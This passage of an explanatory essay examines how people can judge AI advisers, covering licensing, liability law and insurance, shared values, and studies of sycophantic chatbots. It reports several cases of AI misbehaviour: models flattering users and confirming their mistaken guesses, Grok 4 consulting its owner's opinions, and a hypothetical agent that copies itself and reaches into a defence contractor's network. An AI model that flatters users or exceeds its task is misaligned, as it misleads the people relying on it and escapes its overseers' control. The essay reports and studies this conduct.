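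A licence is informative only if people without one cannot pretend to have it. California applied this principle to AI in AB 489, a law in force since January 2026. It prohibits developers and deployers of AI systems from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the advice. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the state's health licensing boards can enforce the ban. Chatbots may still answer medical questions, but patients have to judge the answers by other means.

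An AI system could take a medical licensing exam, but a good result would predict less about it than about a doctor, because an AI system's abilities are less even. If a regulator withdrew a medical AI system's licence, the company that sells it, rather than the system itself, would lose income, as a drug company does when a regulator withdraws its drug.

### What an AI system itself can lose

Giving reasons is the part of accountability that AI systems manage best. An assistant will explain its answer at any hour and reply to every objection, so it would pass Anderson's test, which screens out people who ignore their critics. But a patient who cannot judge Dr Brandt's replies cannot judge the assistant's either. A doctor is also more careful because she may have to explain her advice to the patient or his lawyer after the outcome is known. If an assistant advised him instead, the company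 may have replaced the model by then, and any explanation would come from a different one.

Penalties are harder to apply to an AI system. It has no livelihood, and it loses nothing when a user catches it in a confident error and stops using it. It will answer the next person the same way unless its developer changes it. It may apologise, but it could write the same apology whether or not it minded the mistake, so the apology is no evidence that it cares about its standing.

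Punishing an AI agent also requires identifying it and keeping track of it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that human accountability depends on "identity friction". People cannot easily change their fingerprints or their circle of acquaintances, so a doctor who loses her licence will struggle to start again under another name. A penalised AI agent might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Some company owners similarly close an indebted firm and reopen the business as a new one, but copying software is much cheaper.

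It may not even be clear how many agents there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper models. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheaper models no longer exist, the surviving systems all say they followed instructions, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

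Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification that the law would need in such a case. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human or company that can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the agent itself, as a lasting unit with stable goals, so that a penalty can affect what it does next. They argue that thin identity is not enough, because owners often cannot foresee or watch everything an agent does. If a shop assistant attacks a customer, the law can punish the assistant as well as the shop, and the assistant is best placed to prevent the attack.

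Maritime law offers a precedent for holding a thing responsible. Leibo and colleagues describe how a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it has done, even if its owner is abroad or hiding behind other companies. This works because the ship is valuable and unique. Seizing one copy of an AI agent would achieve little if others were still running, so a court would need to take something scarce, such as money or the right to operate. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance, which they compare to the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a master set aside for a slave's business dealings and that limited the master's liability.

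They sketch two ways of rebuilding identity friction. In one, each agent has a permanent, non-transferable identity and a deposit it can lose. In the other, an agent can operate only within a network of supervisors and organisations, who suffer some of the consequences if it causes harm. The network design looks more promising for a person seeking advice, because some of the penalty falls on people and firms that cannot copy themselves.

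Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued in its own name. Agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, so the agents running the corporation would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages and to keep out other agents that might waste its funds. Corporations that organised themselves badly would run out of money. The proposal is untested, and it would work only if agents' goals were stable enough for losing money to matter to them. It also has the usual weakness of limited liability: a corporation with $1,000 cannot lose more than $1,000, however much harm it does.

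### Does training count as a penalty?

Developers already penalise AI systems for errors during training by giving bad answers a low reward, which makes similar answers less likely. This may make a system more careful than a doctor who fears a lawsuit, but it does not guarantee that the model learns the intended lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare the model to a puppy whose owner scolds it for urinating in the living room, and which concludes that the bedroom is allowed.

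Even if training works perfectly, the user cannot rely on it the way he relies on what a doctor stands to lose. Good and poor models are both trained with rewards and penalties, so knowing about the training does not help him tell them apart. By contrast, he can see that Dr Brandt has a licence and work out why a false claim would be bad for her before he knows anything about her past answers. To learn whether training made a model careful, he needs test results, which are a track record.

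The reply is stronger on confidence. A developer could penalise confident errors more heavily than hesitant ones, which would create a threshold much like Dr Brandt's. If the training succeeded, the model would sound sure only when it was likely to be right, and its confidence would be informative without any fear of punishment. But only testing can show that the training succeeded, so the user would still have to take the threshold on trust or rely on someone who had measured it.

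### Who answers for an AI system's advice

Since the system itself has little to lose, people may look instead to the developer who built it, the company that deployed it, or the professional who signed off its work. A well-known developer has a lot of money and reputation at stake, but these depend much more on the system's overall error rate than on any single answer. If an assistant gives ten million answers a day, its developer has a strong reason to reduce the number of bad ones, but nobody at the company looks at the heart patient's answer before he reads it. Dr Brandt's own stake gives her a reason to think again about his case in particular.

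A professional who signs an AI system's work can restore that kind of stake. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) mentions an American lawyer who relied on AI tools and filed court documents containing false information in October 2024. The judge recommended a fine of $15,000. Other lawyers have paid fines of $1,000 or more for similar errors. A lawyer who knows about these fines has a reason to check each citation, and her client has a reason to prefer a signed document to an unsigned one.

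The client also has to ask what a professional's signature now means. In an opinion piece, *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) observes that the law still requires a licensed doctor to prescribe and a licensed engineer to approve a bridge, although AI increasingly does part of the thinking. The licence was evidence of the professional's own judgement, and it is weak evidence that she can catch a machine's mistakes. Lovén suggests certifying particular ways of working with AI, as aviation authorities certify pilots for particular types of aircraft. He also suggests making professionals strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so they would have to pay for errors even if they had been careful. That would give them a larger stake, but it would improve the answers only if they had the time and skill to check them. Otherwise, it would only compensate clients for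 the machine's errors.

Two experiments suggest how the public divides trust and responsibility when both a person and an AI system are involved. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half the conditions, the adviser at first failed to notice that the student had chosen an invalid course. Some advisers found the error themselves by checking a rule book. Others asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or had one that monitored the conversation and raised the problem automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

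| How errors came to light | Willingness to use the adviser again, no error (1 to 7) | After an error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser checked the rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asked the AI assistant | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI assistant monitored automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Participants who had seen the adviser's error rated her lower on expertise, integrity and benevolence, even though the error did no harm. The effect on expertise was the largest. Trust in the AI assistant did not reliably rise when it had caught a mistake. The drop in willingness to return looks smaller with AI support, but the differences between the three drops could be due to chance, and the study was large enough to detect only fairly big differences.

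Kim and colleagues conclude that people continued to hold the human adviser responsible. They inferred this from where trust fell and did not ask participants about responsibility. The AI assistant was also right every time and gave no reasons, so participants had little to judge it by. A simpler reading is that participants lowered their trust in the only party they had seen make a mistake. On either reading, an expert who lets patients see an AI system correct her may lose their trust without the system gaining it, which gives her a reason to hide such corrections.

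Leib and colleagues did ask about responsibility, although the advice in their study was selfish or generous rather than right or wrong. Decision-makers chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some had first read advice from a person or from the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged their choices. Each judge could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for each point spent.

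Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent 4.35 points when the person had first received selfish advice from a human and 4.33 when it came from the AI. Participants thus punished people slightly less after bad advice, and its source made almost no difference. They also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). They gave human advisers whose selfish advice was followed an average of 37.79 and the AI 35.74. That gap is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, and it comes from an exploratory analysis.

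The size of both numbers matters more than the small gap between them. People placed most of the responsibility on the person who acted, but they assigned more than a third of it to an AI system that could not bear any of the consequences. They also had no way to punish the human advisers in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, someone else has to bear the AI system's share, and who that is depends on the law.

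### What the law offers someone harmed by a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal considered a company's responsibility for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards, but employees later told him he could not. According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, he claimed the price difference of about $880, and the tribunal described the airline as suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity".

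The tribunal rejected that idea. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports its finding that Air Canada owed users a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. It also held, as Business Law Today notes, that customers do not have to check one part of a company's website against another. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, so it has limited weight as precedent.

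Moffatt had an unusually easy case. The chatbot belonged to the airline and made a plain statement about the airline's own fares, and he could put an exact figure on his loss. The heart patient would find it much harder to sue the maker of a general assistant. He would normally have to show that the company owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the answer, rather than his illness, caused the harm. Small claims also give a company little to lose unless many people bring them. If one misled customer in 100 recovered the same amount as Moffatt, each wrong answer would cost the airline an average of about $6.50 in damages.

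Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, some claimants will not have to prove carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can also presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

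The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt. It may not always help the heart patient either, because its recitals state that information is not a product. Courts will have to decide when a wrong medical answer is a software defect and when it is just wrong information.

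California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Companies therefore can't shift the blame to a system that cannot pay compensation. The law gives people no new right to compensation, however. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

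The frontier-safety laws of California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These laws address catastrophic risks and do not cover ordinary wrong answers, such as bad heart advice given to one patient.

Companies also use their terms of service to reduce what they could lose. In its December 2024 terms for users outside Europe, for example, OpenAI told users not to rely on its output as a substitute for professional advice, and limited its liability to $100 or the fees a user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Doctors have much less freedom to do this. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital form that required a patient to give up his right to sue for negligence. Under the EU directive,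 companies likewise cannot use a contract to exclude their liability for defective products.

A disclaimer is weak evidence that a system is unreliable, because the makers of good and bad systems have the same reason to include one. But it does show the user how little the company has promised him. If a court would enforce the $100 limit, L in the formula is tiny for his own claim, so the assistant's confident tone doesn't mean that anyone has staked money on its answer.

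### Pledges and insurance

A company that wants to show confidence in its answers could do the opposite of disclaiming them and promise to pay for errors. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, models firms that use AI for professional work and differ in how well their staff catch its mistakes. The better firm expects to pay out less often, so a pledge costs it less:

expected cost = chance that the AI errs × chance that staff miss the error × chance that the client can prove it × amount pledged.

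Suppose two radiology firms use an AI system that misreads 10% of difficult scans. One firm has kept its radiologists in practice, and they miss 20% of the AI's errors. The other firm's radiologists have lost the habit of checking and miss 80%. Clients can prove half of the errors that the radiologists miss. A promise to pay $10,000 for each proven error would cost the better firm an average of $100 per difficult scan and the worse firm $400. If clients will pay $250 extra for a guaranteed reading, only the better firm gains by offering one, so clients can tell from the guarantee which firm is better.

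The pledge stops working if clients cannot collect it. If neither firm could pay more than $2,000, the same promise would cost them $20 and $80. Both would profit from making it, so clients would learn nothing from it. Insurance adds the insurer's money to the firm's own, but whether that solves the problem depends on how the insurer sets its price. In the table below, P is the premium that an insurer charges both firms if it cannot tell them apart.

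| Arrangement | Cost to better firm | Cost to worse firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, clients can collect $10,000 | $100 | $400 | $300 |
| No insurance, clients can collect $2,000 | $20 | $80 | $60 |
| Insurer pays 90% and charges both the same | $10 + P | $40 + P | $30 |
| Insurer pays 90% and audits each firm | $10 + $90 | $40 + $360 | $300 |

An insurer that charges every firm the same price makes the pledge more likely to be worth something to an injured client, but it removes most of the difference between what the pledge costs good firms and bad ones, which is what made it informative. An insurer that inspects firms and prices each one accordingly restores that difference. In Bauer's fuller model, extra cover from an insurer that does not audit does not widen the range of jobs for which a single pledge can separate good firms from bad. He adds that if audit results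 became public, clients could read them directly and would need the pledge less. The model is theoretical, and Bauer works for a compliance consultancy, which could benefit from more auditing, but the main point follows from simple arithmetic.

Bauer reports that insurers began offering policies specifically for AI liability in 2025 and 2026, some with limits in the tens of millions of dollars per organisation. But since January 2026, some general liability policies have excluded generative AI. A company's ordinary business insurance may therefore no longer cover its chatbot, and a user has no easy way to find out.

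Those limits can also be less generous than they look, because an AI system can make the same mistake with many people before anyone notices. A $50 million policy would give 10,000 injured patients $5,000 each. A single doctor could hardly harm so many people in the same way, so a much smaller policy may adequately cover all her patients.

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctronic said it had obtained malpractice insurance covering the system. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked without that check.

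The policy means there should be money to compensate a patient in Utah if a renewal harms him. It is also evidence that the renewal will be correct if the insurer studied the doctors' reviews and would have refused to cover a system that did badly. But if the insurer charged a standard price without looking at the reviews, it could have covered a worse system on the same terms.

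## Shared values and interests

People also ask whether an adviser is on their side. They may mean that she has goodwill and cares how things turn out for them, that her interests are aligned with theirs so that she gains when they do, or that she has similar moral or political values and would weigh a hard choice as they would. They ask because insurance can compensate a patient for bad advice without showing that his doctor was trying to help him, and because a doctor who would lose her licence for a false statement can still tell him only true things and steer him towards the treatment that suits her.

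An adviser can have goodwill, shared interests or shared values without the other two. The heart patient's sister may love him but disagree with him about religion and taxes. His business partner has an interest in his recovery because she needs him back at work, even if she dislikes him. A stranger in the waiting room may vote as he does and not care whether he recovers.

All three can affect what an expert tells people, even if she never lies. Interests influence what researchers study. A company that makes a device for heart procedures has a reason to pay for trials of the device, but not for trials of a cheap drug that might replace it. Each trial may be honest, yet a cardiologist who reads them all will know far more about the device than about the drug. Goodwill affects what information she volunteers, such as the fact that many patients with extra heartbeats do well without treatment.

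Values matter when the evidence is uncertain and an expert has to choose which error to risk. Let p be the probability that the patient's extra beats are dangerous, M the harm of missing a dangerous case and F the harm of a false alarm. A doctor does less harm on average by calling the beats dangerous if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M).

A doctor who thinks a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm should warn the patient whenever the probability that the heartbeats are dangerous is above 10%. One who thinks the two errors are equally bad should do so only above 50%. If both put the probability at 30%, the first will call the heartbeats dangerous and the second will call them harmless, although they agree about the evidence. They could just tell the patient the probability, but values can also affect how it is estimated. Bennett notes that epidemiologists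 who model the spread of a virus have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate infections.

### Why following advice takes more than believing it

Experts' values matter even more when they recommend something. Bennett discusses a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer that shows no sign of having spread. She believes what her doctor tells her about the treatment options without checking it, and the doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. The woman has recently divorced and gone back to work, and chemotherapy would mean months of great discomfort. If she suspects that the doctor has underestimated how much her job matters to her, or has considered only her medical risk, she has a good reason to reject the recommendation while still believing what the doctor said about the options.

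However, her doctor does not need to share her values. A doctor who would personally give up any job to reduce the risk can still understand that this patient would not, and advise her accordingly. On Bennett's account, she needs good reason to think that the doctor has good grounds for believing the treatment fits her values. Similar values are one sign of this, since a doctor who shares hers has less to learn about her, but a careful conversation could also give her that reason.

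Credentials and consensus are weaker support for a recommendation than for a factual claim. Bennett gives the example of someone from an ethnic minority who accepts what public health experts say about a pandemic but worries that their advice to work from home suits people with office jobs. Knowing that all the experts agree would not reassure him. He might even take their agreement as a sign that they belong to the same privileged group.

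### How people allow for an adviser's incentives

Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, modelled how a rational listener would treat an adviser who has something to gain. The adviser in their model wants to maximise

λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × adviser's own gain,

where λ is 0 for a completely selfish adviser and 1 for a completely selfless one. Suppose that an inferior credit card would cost the listener 10 points and earn the adviser a bonus worth 40. For a devoted partner with a λ of 0.9, the total is −5, so she would not recommend the card. For an acquaintance with a λ of 0.5, it is 15, so he would. The bonus is therefore a good reason to doubt the acquaintance but not the partner.

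Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 626 people, who rated advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit card scenario, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. People believed the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less if they thought the adviser cared about them.

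A simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's gain from her benevolence, predicted these ratings about as well as the model did. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 555 people, in which the adviser and the listener both gained. In the credit card scenario, for example, they split the bonus. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more, as the model predicted and the simpler rule did not. People evidently consider whether an incentive works for or against them, at least when they know exactly what the adviser will earn, as participants in these experiments did. The researchers excluded 83 people from the second experiment for not understanding that both sides would gain.

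Knowing an adviser's incentive can also make some of her advice more convincing. Suppose Dr Brandt's fee tempts her to recommend a procedure to 95% of the patients who need it and 60% of those who don't. If she recommends it to a patient who started at even odds, he should be only 61% confident that he needs it. But if she advises against it, he should be 89% confident that he doesn't need it, because she gives that advice to 40% of the patients who don't need the procedure and only 5% of those who do.

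### When similar values mislead

The climate experiment that Anderson reports comes from *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman. Participants were more likely to accept the same author as an expert when his conclusion suited their values. Kahan and colleagues found similar patterns for nuclear waste disposal and carrying concealed handguns. They use the term "cultural cognition" for people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that suit their values.

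Judging an expert by his conclusions can be reasonable. Someone with strong evidence that the climate is warming dangerously has some reason to think less of an expert who denies it, just as a history student can dismiss an adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450. The mistake is to count the same belief twice. A person who accepts only the experts who agree with him learns nothing from their agreement, so it should not make him more confident.

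An expert who shares a listener's politics may also share the listener's blind spots, welcoming the same convenient findings and overlooking the same flaws in them, so her agreement adds little. Reluctant agreement from an expert on the other side is better evidence that a finding is true. Shared values are therefore a poor guide to who is right about the climate, though they may help a voter judge whose climate policy they would like.

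### The assistant and the company behind it

An AI assistant earns no fee from a heart procedure and has no colleagues to protect or political career to advance. This makes it look disinterested, which may help explain why people in some surveys trust AI chatbots more than elected officials. The impression is partly correct, because an assistant lacks the incentive that makes Dr Brandt's recommendation suspect. But the company that built the assistant has its own reasons for wanting people to use it.

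Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users place trust in two targets, the assistant and its developer, and that both must be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. By alignment they mean both integrity and benevolence, in the sense that Mayer and colleagues gave those words. Trust can go wrong in four ways:

| Target | Failure of competence | Failure of alignment |
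|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It cannot safely carry out a task, such as managing the user's money | After training on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss illness, it gives plausible but unsafe medical advice |
| Developer | The company lacks the skill to make the assistant safe for its purpose | The company designs a travel assistant to favour hotels and airlines that have paid it |

The travel assistant may be excellent at finding hotels and do exactly what its developer intended. The user thinks of it as a friend who knows his tastes, but he sees only a hotel and some good reasons to stay there. Participants in Oktar and colleagues' experiments could discount advice because they knew about the bonus. A user who knows only that some hotels may have paid for recommendations must either distrust every recommendation a little, including those from honest assistants, or trust them all.

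OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said the ads would not influence its answers. That may well be true, but a user could not confirm it by reading an answer. Influence can also be noncommercial. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. They found out because the app displayed its searches.

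Manzini and her co-authors worked at Google and Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants, but their account implies that a user with good evidence about the assistant's ability would still need evidence about the company's motives. They want that evidence to come from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside bodies that can inspect both. Such evidence would give users what some philosophers call confidence, which depends on rules and safeguards rather than on beliefs about anyone's motives. For example, a patient can rely on a hospital without knowing the people who work there.

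### Seeing one's own preferences in an AI system

People also tend to assume that an AI system shares their preferences. In He and colleagues' main experiment, the 300 participants made their own choices before predicting what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. Given 100 tokens to share with a stranger, they gave away 27 on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. They could also bet part of 100 tokens on a gamble with a 35% chance of tripling the stake and a 65% chance of losing it. They bet 32 on average and expected GPT-4o to bet 36, but it bet 12.

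Averages like these could arise if everyone pictured the AI as a typical person, but He and colleagues found that individuals also pictured it as someone like themselves. For each extra token participants gave to the stranger, their predictions of GPT-4o's gift rose by about a third of a token. The link was positive in all nine problems and, on average, nearly as strong as when other participants predicted people's choices. Generous people thus expected a generous AI and selfish people a selfish one, but all of them were predicting the same model's choices, so some must have been wrong.

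Such a mistake can lead people to delegate decisions they should make themselves. In a simple version of He and colleagues' model, the user's loss is the square of the gap between the AI's choice and the one he would want. If the gap is 10, the loss is 100. A user who projects 40% of his own preference onto the AI expects a gap of 6 and a loss of 36. If deciding for himself would take time and effort equivalent to a loss of 50, he delegates the decision and ends up 50 worse off than if he had made it himself.

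The experiment took place in January 2025 with a model that knew nothing about individual users. An assistant that remembers years of conversations with a user could match his preferences better. He would still need a way to tell whether the match was real, and might look at how often the assistant agrees with him.

### What agreement is worth when an adviser agrees with everyone

An adviser's agreement is evidence of shared values only if the adviser would have disagreed with someone who had different ones. A friend who supports the heart patient in a quarrel with his brother tells him something about her outlook if she might have sided with the brother instead. If she tells each brother that he is right, neither learns what she thinks. A sycophantic assistant does this with millions of people, so its agreement is not evidence that it shares anyone's values.

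Sycophancy also makes agreement weaker evidence about facts. Suppose a user is right half the time on questions with two possible answers. An adviser sometimes repeats the user's answer, and otherwise gives an independent answer that is right 90% of the time.

| How often the adviser repeats the user | Chance the user is right if the adviser agrees | Chance the user is right if it disagrees | Share of the user's errors that it corrects |
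|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Half the time | 63% | 10% | 45% |
| 90% of the time | 52% | 10% | 9% |

When an adviser nearly always agrees with the user, its agreement is little evidence that the user is right. Its disagreement is still just as informative, because it never disagrees just to please the user, but the user hears it much less often. A user who knows how sycophantic the adviser is can ignore most of its praise and take every objection seriously, while one who thinks it is impartial will become too confident.

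Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how strong the tendency toward sycophancy can be. They used instructions to create an objective version of GPT-5.4-mini, told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions. The default version had no such instructions.

| Version | Accuracy on a general knowledge test | Accuracy on another test after a user kept pushing for a different answer | Cleared both sides of the same quarrel |
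|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 41% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 63% |

The versions did equally well when nobody put pressure on them, so an ordinary benchmark would not have distinguished them. The last column comes from 1,591 conflicts that the researchers presented once from each side. Even the objective version cleared both people in a fifth of these conflicts, perhaps because nobody was to blame in some of them. The strongly sycophantic version cleared both people three times as often.

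An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false if it picks its evidence to fit what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 obeyed. The rule was that all three had to be even, but a participant might guess that each number had to be two more than the last. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10 and 12, that example fits both the guess and the real rule, so it cannot reveal the mistake. An example such as 2, 8 and 14 would reveal it, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

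Of those who gave a final answer, 29.5% found the rule when the chatbot drew its examples at random from a prepared list. Only 8.4% found it when the chatbot chose examples to confirm their guesses, and 5.9% did when the chatbot was GPT-5.1 with no instructions on choosing examples. The default chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as openly sycophantic ones did. The difference between the random and confirming conditions is large, though it may be exaggerated because more people dropped out of the random one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a similar problem in a mathematical model, in which a user reasons perfectly from what she hears but wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial.

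### Whether people trust a sycophantic assistant more

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Participants gave the objective version, which had best resisted pressure to change its answers, an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. They also found it the least respectful and least satisfying of the four. They may have liked it less partly because it made them doubt themselves. Their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the default.

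The participants did not knowingly choose a less accurate assistant, since the accuracy tests were separate from the discussions, which were about questions with no agreed answer. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have disliked the way it disagreed. They also did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default, which already flattered users a good deal.

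Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found a similar preference when people had more at stake. In one of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who used the sycophantic version were more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more, including on moral grounds. A friend who always took their side might have earned the same trust, but she would have to live with the consequences of the quarrel and might know the other person.

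*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Most participants preferred a sycophantic style when they had a choice, because it made them feel most understood and not because it gave better advice. After three weeks of using such an AI, participants were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. It is sensible to want an adviser who makes you feel understood, since Bennett's cancer patient needed a doctor who knew what mattered to her. But an assistant can make users feel understood by approving of whatever they say.

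*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports that people's ratings of an AI's trustworthiness and competence rose as its answers went from critical to moderately supportive, then fell when the answers became openly sycophantic. People seem able to recognise blatant flattery but may be worse at noticing the ordinary kind they are used to.

### Evidence that users can adjust

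*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that sycophancy does less damage than many people fear. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after a few minutes with a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push them further apart.

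This is probably because 38% of the considerations still went against the user, and because people who expect some flattery can allow for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their original leaning than less frequent users did. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect, but still did not leave people further apart in their views than deciding alone. Participants also found that version less useful, which suggests that companies would gain little by making their models flatter users more.

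These results are compatible with those of Batista and Griffiths, whose participants saw only a few examples and had no opposing arguments to weigh. A slanted adviser can still help people if it passes on some unwelcome information. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks were mostly small economic decisions, and people may find it harder to discount flattery about a marriage or a feud. To correct fully for sycophancy, users would have to ignore much of the assistant's agreement, so they could not treat that agreement as a sign of shared values.

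### Published statements of a model's values

Users who cannot infer an assistant's values from its agreement with them could read its developer's description of those values. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in May 2024. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models since 2023 and released a much longer version in January 2026. Both documents tell the models to be honest and avoid sycophancy. The Model Spec says that an assistant should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and the constitution says that Claude should give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice.

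Some AI companies publish detailed standards for their models' values, and few doctors publish anything comparable about their own. A written standard lets critics point to a particular answer and say that it breaks a promise, which could embarrass the company. But any company can publish admirable principles, whether or not its models follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already warned against sycophancy when the company released an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o flatter users.

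Outsiders can test models against these documents. Naveed and Fain tested an OpenAI model without added instructions, and it agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where an unbiased model would average 50%. This is evidence that the model's behaviour departs from the published standard. Tests can also reveal flaws in the documents themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models requests that set one value against another, such as a company's profits against fairness. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models behaved very differently, and traced many of these to vague or conflicting principles.

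Users could rely on such tests as patients rely on a medical board, if the testers were independent and repeated the tests for each new model. But users would learn more from the tests about the assistant than about the company. A company might truthfully report that its model never flatters anyone and still take payments from hotels. Somebody would have to inspect the company's contracts to rule that out.

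### Assistants with a political side

Another possibility is an assistant that openly takes the user's side. In 2023, the researcher David Rozado spent less than $300 training a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which he called RightWingGPT, to give right-leaning answers. Such assistants have an advantage over those with a hidden slant, because users can allow for a bias they know about, as they do with a newspaper's editorial line. They could also be useful for recommendations, since a devout person who wants advice about a funeral may prefer an assistant that takes her faith for granted.

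People who relied on a partisan assistant for questions of fact would repeat the error in Kahan and colleagues' experiment, because they would be choosing their expert by its conclusions. The assistant's partisan label would also be weak evidence of goodwill. If a few hundred dollars can give a model a political outlook, a company that cares only about subscriptions can sell one assistant to conservatives and another to progressives. Each assistant's answers would match its customers' views, even though the company shared neither group's values.

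### The case for an adviser with no side

People do not always want an adviser who resembles them. Two brothers dividing an inheritance need a valuer both can accept, and she would be less useful if she shared one brother's interests. Similarly, an assistant that gives everyone the same account of the evidence could give common ground to people who would never accept each other's experts. Conlon and Schwardmann's results offer some support for this, since one chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across political divides.

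No adviser can be neutral about everything. An assistant that tells the heart patient whether his extra beats are dangerous must use a threshold, and every threshold favours either false alarms or missed dangers. If millions of people use the same assistant, a mistaken threshold or hidden slant will affect them all in the same direction, whereas the biases of a thousand doctors may partly cancel out.

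Bennett's point about the cancer patient suggests a way to limit the problem. The assistant can give the patient the probability, ask how he would weigh a needless procedure against a missed danger, and base its recommendation on his answer. It would then serve his values without having to share them. Testers could check this by asking the same medical question on behalf of a cautious patient and a bold one. The recommendation should change while the probability stays the same. A sycophantic assistant would fail if it told a patient who hoped to avoid the procedure that his risk was lower.

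## Fluency, confidence and warmth as signals

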